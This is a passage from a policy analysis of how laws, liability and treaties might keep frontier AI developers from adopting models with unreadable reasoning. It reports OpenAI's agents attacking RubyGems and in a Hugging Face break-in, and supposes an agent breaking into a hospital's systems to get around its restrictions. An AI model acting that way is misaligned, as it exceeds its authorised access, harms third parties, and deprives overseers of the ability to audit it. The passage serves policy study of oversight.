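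Antitrust law is another obstacle. Rivals that agree to hold back a product can break the law even if they have a good reason. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before it worked on safety. That is true of measures a company takes alone, but a joint limit on how fast companies improve their products is legally riskier. Cotra notes that companies find it socially and legally hard to share details privately with competitors, and that they learn about one another's methods mainly from publications. A government could remove most of the antitrust risk by setting the limit itself.

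### Laws that bind a company to its own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of leading models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

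California's law turns a developer's voluntary promise into a legal duty for as long as the promise stays in its framework. A company would break the law by secretly ignoring its own pledge to pause, but it could legally rewrite the pledge if it explained why. This gives companies a reason to revise their promises openly, as Anthropic did. It also gives them a reason to promise less, since California doesn't dictate how strict the framework has to be.

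New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state tells developers which training methods they may use. Fines of this size alone wouldn't deter a developer that expected to save $75 million by breaking the law, even if it was sure the state would find out.

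The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering training. The code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter has to notify the EU's AI Office of changes to its framework, and explain them, within five business days. It also promises to continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it sets itself. Its reports to the AI Office should describe new architectures that greatly improve efficiency or capability, and any sign that the model's chain of thought has become harder for people to read.

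Under the AI Act, fines for developers of these models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, enough to deter the $75 million breach even if the chance of discovery were only one in 20. But switching to a less readable design isn't a breach in itself. The developer has to report the change and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. European officials would then know more than the public does about a model such as Astra, though they might have little power to change its design.

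### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had drafted three bills that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compared them:

| Bill | Who would test models | Main power | Limits on the pace of development |
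|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or public use | Blocking models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Licensing, with approval before release | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | No |

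The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator make companies set and keep "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into developing a model. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The same power might cover a requirement for readable reasoning if the regulator decided that people can't oversee a model without it, although the bill's supporters have presented it mainly as a way to control pace.

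Unlike private auditors, government evaluators with this authority could see a model before the company's own staff used it, and the Commerce Secretary could act on what they found. Their expertise would be limited, because they would have to judge safety with the same immature science that worries Cotra.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though emergency orders to halt would be available almost immediately. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks models can complete would double five times in those 18 months, to 32 times as long. Detailed technical limits written into the bill today would probably be useless by then, so it makes sense to let a regulator set them later.

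The bill's prospects are uncertain. It has one Republican sponsor, and Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject. At the unveiling of a government chatbot earlier on the day of the accord, he said he would "never stifle" the technology's growth, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. However, the accord mentions that codifying its four steps in law might eventually make sense.

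### Can a court judge what nobody can read?

Courts can also punish a developer after its model has caused harm. In a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law on computer access and fraud. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. One advantage of liability over a detailed rule is that nobody has to decide in advance which training method is dangerous. The developer pays for the damage whatever method it used, so it has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent harm.

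Liability works only if the victim can prove what happened. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), an article in the online publication Lawfare, argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make models more capable in ways that make them harder for people to scrutinise. One of its examples is an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May 2026, which independent researchers discovered only months later.

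In a lawsuit over an agent that broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would want to know whether the agent had misunderstood an instruction, followed one faithfully or set out to get around its restrictions. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could look for answers in the agents' written reasoning. If a model did most of its planning without writing it down, investigators would have only a list of its actions, and the developer could offer whichever explanation suited it best.

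A developer could weaken the evidence against itself by making its models' reasoning less readable. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by reversing the burden of proof, so that a developer unable to show why its agent caused harm would be liable by default. Readable reasoning would then save companies money in court, which would partly offset the monitorability tax. This would work best for harms that a company can afford to pay for, because no court could make a developer compensate victims if the catastrophe had bankrupted the developer or killed the victims.

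### Developers outside the agreement

A law in California or Brussels can reach foreign companies that do business there, but it can't control how a laboratory elsewhere trains a model for its home market. Only governments can make agreements that cover every leading developer, and so far they have agreed on very little. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A few days later Trump asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" He was reluctant to cooperate further because he thought the United States was ahead.

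Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. Countries could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder. A "speed limit" on models that can develop better versions of themselves would be the hardest. Amodei argued that a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by slowing from an extremely fast pace to a fairly fast one, and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

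In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check an agreement on AI training they would need access to a data centre's records to learn what its chips had been training. A country that suspected cheating would also have little time to respond, because growing computing power shortens the time a rival needs to catch up. Governments could restrict the supply of chips to a country that refused to join the agreement or broke it, but they would need to know where the chips are. In December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed.

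Chinese laboratories have made some voluntary promises. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that Zhipu AI was one of 16 companies that signed a pledge in 2024, and that the British technology secretary at the time said the signatories had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. Each company decides what counts as sufficient, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

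Laboratories that publish their models' weights are in one respect easier to check than American companies that don't, because anyone can download an open model, count its layers and test how well a monitor reads its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues could work out the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro from published information, while outsiders still have to rely on what OpenAI says about Astra's. But outsiders can't tell from the weights what the laboratory rewarded in training. The laboratory also can't enforce limits on use after publication, because anyone with enough computing power can train the model further or, if its design allows, run it with more loops. An agreement that covers open models therefore has to apply before the weights are published.

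Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, Delaney and colleagues argued that whether careful developers need such an agreement to keep reasoning readable depends on the monitorability tax. If the tax is small, companies might keep the rule voluntarily. If it is larger, domestic law could be necessary, and if unmonitorable models gained a very large advantage, countries would have to coordinate.

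By the earlier estimates, giving up looped layers would delay a developer by one to two and a half months. If the best Chinese laboratories were six months behind and adopted looping, American companies that gave it up would still lead by at least three and a half months. They would mainly need assurance that their American competitors had given it up too, which audits or a federal law could provide. If neuralese were ten times as efficient, giving it up could delay a developer by 30 months. A Chinese laboratory that started six months behind and used neuralese successfully could then end up two years ahead, and no American law could solve that problem without Chinese cooperation.
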